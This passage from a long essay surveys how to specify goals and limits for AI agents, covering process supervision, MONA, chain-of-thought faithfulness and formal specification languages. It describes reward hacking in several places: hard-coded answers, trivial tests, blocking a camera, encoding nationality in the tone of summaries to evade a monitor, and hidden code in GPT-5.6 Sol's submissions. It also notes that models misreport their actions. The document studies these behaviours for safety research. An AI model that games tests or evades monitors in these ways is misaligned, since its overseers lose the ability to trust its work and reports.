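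The rule is "the more one claims, the more one must enable". Enabling means teaching a skilled person to make and use the invention. An inventor does not have to describe every member of a class, and the rule allows a reasonable amount of testing. A few examples can be enough if the inventor also identifies a general quality that makes the whole class suitable. The Court took this exception from an 1895 case about light bulbs. Two inventors made a bulb with a filament of carbonised paper and claimed all fibrous and textile materials. Thomas Edison then used bamboo, and they sued him. They lost because most fibrous materials do not work and they had not identified what made some of them suitable.

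Courts ask for much the same under a separate requirement that the patent show the inventor actually had the invention. In *Brita v. ITC*, a recent case that the law firm Reed Smith describes, the patent claimed any gravity-fed water filter that had certain properties and reached a performance score, but it taught only one technology that worked. The inventor needed to give either a representative set of examples or a structural feature common to all the filters. Reed Smith wants courts to apply the same test to patents that name a desired outcome and add only that AI will achieve it.

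Someone who gives an agent an outcome goal approves a class of plans by its function, usually with a few examples in mind. Plans 1 and 2 are acceptable ways to make the payroll tests pass, but that doesn't show that the other plans with the same result are acceptable. The light-bulb exception suggests that the wider permission would be justified if the plans shared a known feature that made them all acceptable. Producing software that calculates every employee's pay correctly might be such a feature, if the company could check it, but passing the tests is not.

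### Rules about results and rules about methods

Regulators face the same choice when they write rules for firms. To protect workers from dust, a regulator can write a prescriptive rule that orders factories to install a certain filter. It can instead use performance-based regulation, capping the amount of dust in the air and letting each factory decide how to meet the cap. This has the same appeal as an outcome goal, because the factory may know a cheaper method than the regulator, and the regulator doesn't have to rewrite the rule when a better filter comes along.

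Montgomery and McLaughlin encourage agencies to consider moving in this direction and use actions by the American railroad and aviation regulators to show how. Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, is more cautious. He finds that the case for performance standards is still mostly theory and conjecture, because researchers have done little empirical work on their strengths and weaknesses. He advises officials to compare each kind of rule with its alternatives, paying close attention to enforcement and possible unintended consequences. So the evidence from regulation does not show that either kind of rule is generally better.

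The Volkswagen scandal shows how a performance standard can fail. American emissions rules limit what a car's exhaust may emit and leave the design of the engine to the manufacturer. For years, regulators checked compliance mainly with a laboratory test. Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that recognised the test and ran the emission controls fully only during it, so the cars polluted far more on the road. Within weeks of the scandal breaking, Coglianese (2015) warned regulators about this kind of failure in *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*. According to Nimonik's *The Mirage of Performance Based Regulations*, a company blog post, Coglianese and Jennifer Nash later compared it with a strikingly similar scandal over heavy truck engines in the 1990s.

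Volkswagen's software resembles plan 4, in which the agent hard-codes the answers that the tests expect, because both produce the required result only under test. The emissions test was a proxy for clean air on the road, and human engineers optimised for the proxy, as Goodhart's law describes.

A rule that only required manufacturers to install emission controls would also have failed, because the cars did contain them. American law already banned devices that defeat the controls, but the regulators' usual test could not detect the violation. A method requirement helps only if someone can check the method in the conditions that matter, which for a car means on the road.

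### Contracts with gaps

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI system's reward function with the contract between an employer and a worker. An ideal contract would state what the worker earns for every action in every situation. Nobody can write one, because people fail to foresee situations, thinking them through takes time and money, and a court may be unable to verify what happened. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later or expect a court to fill it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that errors in reward functions, like gaps in contracts, are routine and largely unavoidable.

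Economists have studied what to do when a contract can reward only part of a job. If a school pays teachers by test scores, they spend more time on test practice and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. A fixed salary may work better. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI designers should sometimes reward a measurable result less strongly than they could, or not at all.

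In one example, a robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. When a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over because the reward doesn't depend on the vase. A human worker with the same contract walks around the vase because courts and social norms add implied terms to the written ones. A worker who ignores those terms may have to pay for the vase, lose the job or feel ashamed.

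A rule against breaking vases would not solve the problem in general. If the boxes held medical equipment that injured patients urgently needed, the vase would not matter. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that writing a community's norms into a machine is as impossible as writing a complete contract. They conjecture that any robust solution will need systems that can consult those outside norms, as the worker does.

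The worker in this story knows the implied term and has a reason to respect it. METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that a language model can often infer such a term but not reliably act on it.

### Judging before and judging after

Courts fill gaps in contracts, and decide what counts as an equivalent in patent cases, after the parties have acted. They hear both sides, look at what happened and can take years to decide. People behave better in the meantime because they expect a court to make them pay damages if they don't.

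Reviewing an AI agent's actions afterward can work when they are reversible. If the payroll agent edits the test files overnight, the company can restore them in the morning, but it cannot recall a leaked password or a payment the recipient has already spent. For irreversible actions, a person or program has to decide whether a plan is equivalent to the approved one before the agent carries it out, quickly and without knowing the outcome. Fines and dismissal also have no direct counterpart for an agent, which has no wages to lose. Developers can retrain a model to take approved steps, but they do this after the damage, and the training has to carry over to situations it did not include.

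Patents also differ from goals in that a patent claim restricts other people, whereas a goal directs the conduct of the system that receives it. Even if Morse had won his eighth claim, it would not have required him to print anything. So an overly broad claim does harm by blocking other people's methods, while the harm from an overly broad goal comes from the methods it permits the system itself to use.

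Morse also had a working telegraph before he applied for a patent, so he could easily disclose his method. People often give an agent a task because they do not know how to do it themselves, so they have no method to prescribe. The agent could instead write out its own method and wait for approval, but someone must be able to judge that method, and the agent must then follow it.

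## Can an AI system be held to a method it has disclosed?

Requiring the payroll agent to submit its plan for approval would catch some cheating, since no programmer who knew the software's purpose would accept hard-coded answers. But training can make approval less reliable. If developers reward an agent only for passing the tests, it has no reason to prefer methods that people understand. If they also reward it for getting plans approved, it may learn to write plans that merely sound good. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to reward the method itself during training.

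### Rewarding steps instead of results

In 2022 Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, an organisation building an AI research assistant, argued that developers should supervise a system's process rather than its outcomes. Developers who supervise outcomes adjust every part of a system at once to improve its final score. Stuhlmüller and Byun proposed breaking the task into steps that a person can understand and judging each step by whether it is the right thing to do. Researchers call training that rewards the steps *process supervision*.

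One example is a review of the research on iron supplements. The system first defines the question and searches for papers. It then checks whether each paper studied people similar to the user, was a randomised trial and had a low risk of bias. It discards the papers that fail and combines the rest. A reader can check each step without knowing whether the supplements work. People already trust some results on this basis. Engineers, for example, expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because its deployment followed a plan they understood.

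Stuhlmüller and Byun say that process supervision can train systems for tasks whose results arrive too late to learn from, such as forecasting a policy's effects over thirty years. They also say it gives the system no outcome measure to game. Both benefits depend on a person being able to endorse each step on its merits, so that training never rewards a method nobody can explain.

Ought concedes in its post that training a whole system on its final score could almost always do better by any single measure. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained that way had already replaced more structured ones. A commenter on the post adds that people have limited time for supervision and might do better to spend it specifying the outcome more accurately.

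The early experiments used mathematics. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) distinguish a wrong final answer from a "trace error", a mistake in the working. A solution can contain trace errors and still end in the right answer if, for instance, two slips cancel out. They found that feedback on outcomes was enough to get right answers and needed fewer human labels. Feedback on the process, or an approximation of it, helped when the working also had to be right. They generally recommend outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback elsewhere. The payroll tests are not a complete measure, since hard-coded answers pass them, so this rule favours supervising the agent's process.

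In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) found a clearer advantage on MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems, where process supervision significantly outperformed outcome supervision. Their process-supervised model solved 78% of a representative part of the test set. Process supervision required 800,000 human judgements of single steps. According to *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025), these covered 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. About 95% of the data came from a phase in which the researchers showed people the most convincing wrong solutions, as ranked by the current version of the step-scoring model.

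Labelling by hand is slow and expensive, so later projects automated it. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes a common method that has a model finish a partial solution many times and scores the latest step by the share of attempts that reach the right answer. If 12 of 16 attempts succeed, the step scores 0.75. This is much cheaper, but it gives up what Stuhlmüller and Byun wanted, because a step now scores well if it leads to good results, whether or not anyone can explain why.

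### MONA

Scoring each step by hand does not stop the final result from influencing what the system learns either. In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries actions, and training makes those that led to high reward more likely. An early action normally gets credit for the later rewards it makes possible. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, point out that if process supervision still assigns credit this way, a system can learn steps that look good but also set up a later cheat. They call this multi-step reward hacking, where the high score requires at least two steps, none of which is enough alone.

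The name of their method stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Let sᵢ be the situation at step i and aᵢ the action the system takes. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action that maximises

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …]

which is the reward now plus the expected rewards for the rest of the task. MONA drops the later rewards and favours the action that maximises

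rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a team or another model. It can spend any amount of time considering the future, but it must not base its approval on what the action actually led to. The long-term planning that training rewards therefore comes from the overseer.

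Suppose an agent first writes tests for a payroll function and then writes the function, which those tests grade. The scores below are invented.

| First step | Overseer's score for the tests | Later score for the code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Trivial tests | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the trivial tests because they lead to a higher total reward. MONA compares only the overseer's scores, so it favours the thorough tests as long as the overseer rates the trivial ones a little lower, even if the overseer doesn't detect that trivial tests would let worthless code pass.

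Farquhar and colleagues prove a small theorem about incentives, using a diagram whose arrows show what influences what. A system has a "control incentive" over a quantity if it could score higher by controlling that quantity directly. This requires a path of arrows from the system's action, through the quantity, to something the training rewards. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such paths run through every later state and reward, but in MONA they stop at the current step. The overseer's approval is still on a path, so the system keeps an incentive to make a bad action look good to the overseer.

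### Sorting a sorted list

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In each, they gave both methods the same rewards, so the methods differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

The first experiment resembles the invented example. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google, read a description of a programming problem, wrote ten tests and then wrote code that the tests graded. A second model scored the tests for correctness but was not instructed to consider how much of the problem they covered. After about 500 training steps, the agent with ordinary reinforcement learning was cheating heavily. Asked for a function that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote a function that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent used Python's built-in sorting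 function. It earned less training reward but did better on high-quality tests that the researchers had held back.

MONA did not prevent cheating within a single step. The agent sometimes hard-coded the expected answers, as in the payroll agent's plan 4. Farquhar and colleagues discouraged this by penalizing long code. They argue that single-step cheating is usually easier to detect and prevent, and they advise developers to keep each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately.

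The second environment is a small grid on which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the run when it sees a box go in, so an agent that first blocks the camera can push in a second box and collect the reward twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports results from the data released with the original experiment. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent cheated in 91.5% of cases and did the intended task in 7.7%. With MONA, it cheated in 0.0% and did the intended task in 99.9%. The overseer was ideal, since the researchers computed its approval from a policy that already did the task correctly.

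### How good does the overseer have to be?

Real overseers make mistakes. Farquhar and colleagues added random noise to the approval in the grid environment and found that MONA did the intended task less consistently. Letting the agent look a few steps ahead restored strong performance without cheating, even with a lot of noise.

Basing approval on results was more damaging. In the third environment, which involves loan applications, an action's score depended on how well a fixed copy of the model finished the task after it. The agent learned to steer the copy, and the cheating returned. This is a reason to avoid the automated step scores that *MM-PRM* describes, which also come from outcomes.

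David Lindner, one of the researchers, told Filan (2025) that the model scoring the tests in the coding experiment probably also favoured more comprehensive ones, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. He thinks this is probably the main reason the MONA agent avoided trivial tests. If trivial and thorough tests had scored the same, MONA would have given the agent no reason to prefer either, and the result would have depended on what the agent tended to write at the start. Lindner's team did not run that version. He defends the set-up as realistic, because a human overseer who can't fully evaluate the tests would still find ten identical ones odd.

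Filan also asks him about an objection that the researcher Richard Ngo raised in 2020. An overseer who judges an action by its expected consequences may predict them wrongly. Suppose an AI system has written the first paragraph of a book. The overseer approves it, expecting the book to sell well, without noticing that the book is turning into propaganda for AI. Training then rewards a harmful long-term plan one paragraph at a time. In a blog post about MONA, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah accept that it does not guarantee against this, because every step toward a serious cheat might look like the best one to people.

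Heath replaced the ideal overseer in the grid environment with simple classifiers trained on examples to predict good and bad behaviour. The best run showed no cheating, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained these agents for between 768 and 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most versions only once. As Heath notes, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. It would take much longer training to show whether a learned overseer can keep an agent both honest and useful.

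### Does the system use the method it states?

When the payroll agent's plan describes its actions, the company can check whether the agent followed it. If the plan was to change only the payroll source files, the log will show any edit to a test file. The software around the agent has to produce the log, because models sometimes misreport what they have done.

Checking the steps a model takes can reduce cheating considerably. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports on a monitor that did this for a coding model, Qwen-Turbo, and corrected the reward during training. Across three sets of software-repair tasks, the average rate of attempted cheats fell from 37.76% to 1.31%, and the share of tasks solved without cheating rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. Without the monitor, the model's work could keep passing the automatic checks while its honest performance got worse. Undetected cheats count as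 honest solutions, so these figures may overstate the monitor's benefit.

Farquhar and colleagues worry that training an agent against a check may teach it to evade the check. They imagine an agent that makes money by sending malicious emails and has to get past a scanner. If developers train the agent against the scanner with ordinary reinforcement learning, it may learn to compress the malicious code so that the scanner misses it. The researchers compare this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic and breeding resistant bacteria.

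A method that consists of reasons is harder to check. Two loan officers can both read a file and write "reject", one because of the applicant's income and the other because of their nationality. Farquhar and colleagues built their loan environment around this difference. The agent first summarised an application without mentioning nationality, and a monitor penalised any hint of it. The agent then accepted or rejected the loan based on its own summary, with no access to the original.

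The researchers invented the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that relied on cash flow could average at most

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent scored higher than was possible without using nationality, while the monitor's average penalty stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. The agent had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. For a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it mentioned "a very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only the nationality to English, it warned of "very little disposable income". Changing the nationality labels across the data greatly reduced this agent's performance but made almost no difference to the MONA agent,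 which scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

The monitor did not teach the agent to hide nationality. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so the agent gained by mentioning nationality, but the agent still encoded nationality in the tone. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training. Even so, a reader of the agent's summaries would have seen a fair procedure, but a different one produced the decisions.

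Many current models write out reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Researchers call it faithful if the steps it describes match the process that produced the answer. Nobody can yet read that process directly, so researchers test for faithfulness by changing something and observing the response. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes one test that cuts the reasoning short, inserts mistakes or rewords it. If the answer stays the same after a mistake is inserted, the model probably did not rely on that part of the reasoning.

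In another test, reported in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with hints about the answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Someone who relied on the written reasoning would have missed the hint's influence in most cases.

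Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) points to inconsistencies that appear without them. A model may give the same answer to two logically contradictory questions and support it with a different argument each time. Models that reason at length before answering did better on this measure, though not perfectly. *Lie to Me* cites similar findings and also notes that a model can appear faithful while leaving out factors that mattered. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model is harder to monitor.

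Written reasoning is still useful evidence because it can reveal a model's plan to cheat. The absence of such a plan is much weaker evidence that the model isn't cheating. The payroll company would be safer approving a plan of actions it can check, and reading the resulting code, than approving the agent's reasons.

### What does an understandable method cost?

In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat the grandmaster Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players, who recognised it as brilliant only after the game. An overseer who had to approve each move in advance would probably have rejected it. Farquhar and colleagues accept that such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with their method, MONA. The method excludes plans that people can't understand, whether those plans are harmful or excellent.

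Go is a special case because its rules define winning exactly, so nobody needs to understand a move to know that it helped win. If the score might be wrong, an incomprehensible plan that scores well could be a discovery or exploit a fault in the score, and the overseer may be unable to tell which. But many of the problems people most want AI systems to solve have no exact score and have resisted the methods people already understand. Requiring understandable methods limits AI systems most on those problems.

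Farquhar and colleagues reply that it is easier to evaluate a plan than to invent one and carry it out. A programmer who could not have found the payroll fault in a week might need ten minutes to confirm that a one-line correction is right. Under the strictest form of approval, the overseer asks whether an action would help them finish the task themselves, so they approve only plans they could complete. Farquhar and colleagues expect a looser form to be right more often, in which the overseer estimates how useful the action is if the system continues from there.

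The MONA paper also proves that MONA can do better than its overseer. Suppose the approval for an action equals the total reward an expert could expect to collect afterwards. If the training works perfectly, the MONA system does at least as well as the expert from every starting point, because at each step it can choose the best of all available actions, including ones the expert would not have tried. If the approval reflects the best possible policy, MONA finds an optimal policy. The theorem assumes that the overseer can value each resulting situation accurately, which the experts watching Move 37 could not do.

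An overseer who can't judge a plan can get help, for example by commissioning research or opening a prediction market, in which people bet on whether the plan will succeed. This allows more plans but weakens the requirement that someone understand them. In the loan environment, traders might notice the hidden signal about nationality and correctly predict a high score. The overseer would then reward the cheat without knowing about the signal.

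In January 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, because developers could still detect and correct most cheating. One of the team added in the comments on the blog post that there wasn't much serious reward hacking. METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 make that view hard to maintain for coding tasks. The code that the model hid in its submissions also looks like part of a multi-step cheat, because the model gains nothing until it uses what the code reveals. That strengthens the case for using a method like MONA despite its drawbacks. However, the language models in the MONA experiments took only two steps per task, so the results are weak evidence about an agent that works for hours.

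## Can the limits we want be written in a formal language?

An overseer who approves each step an agent takes may have to judge thousands of them when the agent works for hours. A formal specification needs human judgement mainly when somebody writes it, and a program can then apply it to any number of steps. But this only works if a formal language can express the limit. The main candidates are reward functions, temporal logic and statements about what would have happened in other circumstances. None of them can express all the limits that people plainly want.

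Training mostly uses reward functions. Researchers call a reward function *Markovian* if it depends only on the latest step, meaning the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. A whole history then scores

G = R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The value of a policy is the average of G over the histories it can produce.

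The payroll company's order, □¬edit ∧ ◇□pass, is written in *linear temporal logic* (LTL), which has operators for "always" (□), "eventually" (◇), "next" and "until". *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) points out that LTL can describe many standard exercises briefly. For example, balancing a pole is "always up", and swinging a pendulum upright is "eventually always up". A formula is either true or false of a history, so a policy's value is the probability that the formula is true. Probabilistic versions of the logic allow a specification to include a limit on a probability. Standard verification rejects an agent that edits the tests in one run out of ten thousand, but that agent satisfies the formula P≤0.0001(◇edit).

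Counterfactual statements compare a history with others that did not happen. Some describe what would have followed if the system had acted differently. Others, written in logics such as HyperLTL, specify a relation that must hold between several possible runs.

### A clause against hard-coding

The company's LTL formula still permits plan 4, the hard-coded answers. The obvious repair is to add □¬hardcode, which LTL allows because it treats "hardcode" as a basic proposition. But LTL doesn't specify how to determine whether that proposition is true. Barke and Murali note that a fallible model may have to decide such propositions, such as whether food is "rotten". The new clause is therefore only as reliable as whatever recognises hard-coding, and the agent may write code that gets past it.

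The company could instead specify the result it really wants:

for every employee x, program(x) = correct_pay(x)

This rules out plan 4 and permits all the honest repairs. But someone has to define correct_pay for every combination of tax code, overtime and parental leave, which is most of the work of writing payroll software. The company was using tests because it had no such definition.

A further option is the rule that no set of histories could express, that the repair must not depend on the expected answers. Stating it takes pairs of runs, h₁ and h₂, that start out identical except for the answers in the test files:

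for all such h₁ and h₂, final_code(h₁) = final_code(h₂)

Barke and Murali list a similar property, that an agent's output must not depend on a source marked as unreliable, and suggest HyperLTL for it. They did not find it in the work on agent reliability they surveyed, but they regard it as a natural extension. For the payroll agent it is too strict, because an honest programmer compares the expected answers with the actual ones to find the fault, and different answers might rightly lead to a different repair. It is also too loose, because an agent that calculates the right pay for the twenty imaginary employees itself and hard-codes those figures satisfies the clause.

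### Limits that no reward function expresses

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that for some tasks, no Markovian reward function ranks the acceptable policies above the others. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the agent may pick any of the four directions but must then stick to it.

An invented example shows why this happens. The payroll company wants two different people to review the agent's two changes, so Ann then Ben is fine, and so is Ben then Ann. The state records only which change is waiting. Let r₁ be the reward for the choice of first reviewer and r₂ the reward for the choice of second. The four policies are worth:

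- Ann, Ben: r₁(Ann) + γr₂(Ben)
- Ben, Ann: r₁(Ben) + γr₂(Ann)
- Ann, Ann: r₁(Ann) + γr₂(Ann)
- Ben, Ben: r₁(Ben) + γr₂(Ben)

Whatever the rewards are, the two permitted policies have the same total value as the two forbidden ones, so the permitted policies can't both be worth more than both forbidden ones. The rule can be written in one line of LTL as ◇Ann ∧ ◇Ben.

The problem disappears if the state also records who reviewed the first change. A *reward machine* does this in general, by keeping a small record of what has happened so far and changing the reward accordingly. The result therefore applies to rewards that don't depend on the past, which are the standard kind. Such tasks also occur outside constructed examples. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sets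 had no suitable reward function.

They also give an efficient procedure that takes a task and a finite environment and either produces a reward function for the task or reports that none exists. But the user has to know the environment. Some tasks have a suitable reward function in each of several environments, but no single function that works in all of them.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, examine kinds of task that matter more directly for limits. The first is a priority, such as "keep payroll errors below a threshold, and only then make the software faster". They prove that a single reward function can rank policies by several objectives only if it is a weighted sum of them. In a weighted sum, enough speed can make up for any error. If one error counts as much as 50 units of speed, a gain of 51 units outweighs it. Under the threshold rule, no gain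 in speed makes up for exceeding the threshold, so no reward function can reproduce the rule's ranking except in trivial cases, such as when every policy meets the threshold. A large enough penalty for errors may still make the best policy a compliant one. But training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so Skalse and Abate want the reward to rank the imperfect ones correctly too.

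Caution is similarly hard to specify. Someone might prefer a certain reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model this by making each extra unit of reward worth less than the one before. Skalse and Abate show that, with a discount factor of at least 0.5, no other Markovian reward function can reproduce this preference across all conceivable histories. Whether a gamble is worth taking depends on how much reward the agent already has, which a Markovian reward doesn't take into account.

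Their third kind of task concerns what is possible. An example is "You should always be able to return to the start state", which does not require the agent to go back. The payroll company might similarly require that it can always restore yesterday's records, or always stop the agent. If nobody tries to stop the agent, the history is the same whether or not stopping it would have worked. A reward function can capture such a rule for one known environment if somebody works out in advance which states allow a return, but no single function captures it for all environments. LTL doesn't help, because it describes only what actually occurs. Computation tree logic can express many of these rules because it can describe the different ways a run might branch.

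*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective, and none is best overall. Five of them, including LTL and reward machines, can each express a task that the other four can't. For example, an LTL formula is either true or false of a history, so it can't rank three guaranteed outcomes as good, better and best. Some of the 17 can express everything that those ranked below them can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that no known method can optimise these in general.

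### Goals that a system cannot reliably learn

Even when LTL states a goal exactly, a system may be unable to learn to achieve it. Yang and colleagues use two environments that differ only in which of two actions is correct. In a payroll version of their example, an agent faces two buttons. Pressing either one almost always does nothing, but with a small probability p, one button permanently completes the job and the other permanently destroys the database. The agent doesn't know which button is which, or how large p is.

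The goal is "eventually the job is finished". An agent that keeps pressing the right button succeeds with certainty, and one that keeps pressing the wrong button certainly fails. But until a press has some effect, the agent can only guess. Suppose it may try the buttons in a practice copy first, and the company accepts a probability δ of ending up with a bad policy. The number of practice presses N must then satisfy

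N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For δ = 0.1, this is about 1,600 presses if p = 1/1,000 and about 1.6 million if p = 1/1,000,000. Since p could be smaller still, no number of presses fixed in advance is enough. The same problem applies to limits such as "Never destroy the database" as well as to goals.

With a deadline of 100 presses and p at one in a million, even the right button finishes the job in time only about once in 10,000 attempts, so choosing the wrong one lowers the probability of success by almost nothing. If p is large enough for the choice to matter, it is also large enough for the right button to be learned through practice. Discounting rewards has much the same effect, because it makes a result in the distant future worth very little.

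Yang and colleagues prove this in general for a standard called PAC ("probably approximately correct"). It requires the system to find a nearly optimal policy with high probability, after a number of trials that doesn't grow too fast as the environment gets bigger or the demands get stricter. An LTL formula meets this standard in every environment if and only if some fixed number of steps always settles whether the formula is true. Neither half of the company's order meets this condition. "For the next 10,000 steps the test files don't change, and at the end the tests pass" does, though learning to satisfy it may still take a great deal of practice because the horizon is long. Yang and colleagues also ran existing learning algorithms on the two-button problem, and the practice they needed rose steeply as p fell from 0.1 to 0.001.

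*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reaches the related conclusion that some LTL goals have no learning algorithm of this sort. It also proves that no general method can reliably translate LTL goals into discounted rewards, because LTL goals are too sensitive to small errors. For example, an agent with no chance of editing the test files satisfies "never edit" with probability 1, but if it has a one-in-a-billion chance of editing them by accident at every step, forever, that probability drops to 0.

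These theorems are less damaging than they sound because they concern a system that learns by trial in an environment it knows nothing about. Guarantees become possible if someone knows which events can occur, or the smallest probability any of them has. Existing algorithms also work well in practice, according to the 2021 framework. A company that wants its test files left alone can block edits to them, which requires no learning.

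### Defining harm

Most of the limits so far concern files, buttons and reviewers, but people also want to write "never harm anyone". Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose AI systems with quantitative guarantees in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They point out that this limit needs formal definitions of harm and causation. They cite theoretical proposals for both, including work by Beckers and by Halpern, and accept that neither is easy to formalise in general.

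The counterfactual approach compares what happened to a person with what would have happened otherwise. In its simplest form, an action a harms someone if

U(outcome of a) < U(outcome of d)

where U measures how well off the person is and d is a default action. Suppose faulty software underpays Maria by $200 a month, and the agent's repair reduces this to $50. A rule that nobody may be underpaid counts against the agent. The counterfactual definition does not, since Maria would have lost $200 if the agent had done nothing, and that seems right.

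Now suppose the agent deletes Maria's record at noon, and an old script would have deleted it at one o'clock anyway. Maria misses her pay either way, so under the simple definition the agent did no harm, even though it caused the loss. Philosophers call this *preemption*, and more elaborate theories of causation are meant to handle it.

Choosing the default is a separate problem. Suppose the company assigns the agent to fix the fault and the agent ignores it. If the default is doing nothing, the agent hasn't harmed Maria, but if the default is doing the assigned job, it has cost her $200 a month. Someone has to choose the default by deciding what the agent owes her, which the formula can't determine.

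Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but this only helps if someone can reliably extract its beliefs. People also disagree about whether some cases count as harm, no matter how much they know about them.

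### Eight levels of specification

Dalrymple and colleagues arrange the ways of writing a safety specification on a scale from 0 to 7. The payroll examples here are invented.

| Level | Specification | For the payroll agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | "Make the tests pass" |
| 1 | A pool of human judges evaluates safety | Several programmers review its runs |
| 2 | Natural language, which a black-box AI system interprets | A language model applies the rule "do not cheat" |
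| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to express | □¬edit |
| 4 | Logic at the top level, with neural networks that recognise some human concepts | □¬hardcode, with a trained classifier for hard-coding |
| 5 | Rules made of parts that AI writes and people audit | A model drafts 40 small rules and staff check each one |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety properties, which take substantial effort | A full definition of correct pay and of every permitted effect on the company's systems |
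| 7 | A complete encoding of everything people might want, in all contexts | The same as for any other agent |

The scale ranks approaches by how much safety each would bring if it succeeded, not by how likely it is to succeed. A level 3 rule that holds is worth more than a level 6 rule that nobody finishes. But narrow rules are often proxies, and Dalrymple and colleagues warn that, because of Goodhart's law, a stronger system needs a more accurate specification.

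If we require that a system can satisfy its specification completely, the specification can't include a score with no upper limit. Once the system has satisfied the specification, it has nothing to gain by pushing further, which removes one of the dangers of maximising a reward.

The most convincing proposed specifications are narrow. One would require a machine to refuse every login without the right credentials, and another would prevent a DNA synthesiser from producing certain pathogens. A whole system can also be easier to specify than its parts. For example, we can state that a car must not hit a pedestrian, even though nobody has formally defined what it means to recognise one correctly in a camera image.

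Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the complaint that good specifications are hard to write by arguing that most approaches to AI safety need one, or at least an exact statement of what the system should optimise. They expect AI to help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two candidate specifications give different results. That seems realistic for payroll rules, where staff can settle each case by looking up the law. It would help less with specifying harm, because staff may disagree about what counts as harmful.

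### The case against fixed specifications

Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that a specification of human values will fail if it stays fixed while the system grows more capable and autonomous. The argument combines three old philosophical problems.

Spizzirri's first problem is David Hume's observation that facts alone don't establish what ought to be. Records of what people choose, however many there are, can't show whether a choice came from a deep commitment, a whim or a misunderstanding. The second comes from Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. If he was right, no single score can represent them all. The third is that AI systems change the world for which people wrote the rules. Suppose a rule requires an assistant to get a user's explicit approval before any important action, and years later the user trusts the assistant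 so much that they approve things they would once have refused. The rule then no longer protects the user's independence, even though the assistant still obeys it.

Spizzirri thinks the problems are worse together than separately because the usual remedy for each is vulnerable to another of them. Collecting more data about people's choices is meant to help with Hume's problem, but if values really conflict, the data will contain that conflict. Keeping several objectives instead of one score is meant to help with Berlin's, but the objectives may change meaning as the system changes the world. Spizzirri thinks regular updates help, but that each one only sets another fixed target.

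This is a stronger case against specifying a goal than against specifying a limit. A system that optimises human values has to compare liberty with equality whenever they conflict, whereas a limit only has to sort histories into permitted and forbidden, and can leave the rest of the choice to people. The rule "Never edit the test files" does not require comparing values. The third problem still applies to it in a small way, because if the programmers move the tests into a database, the agent can change them there without editing a file. But someone can notice this and rewrite the rule, so the danger again depends on whether the system moves too fast for people to correct it.

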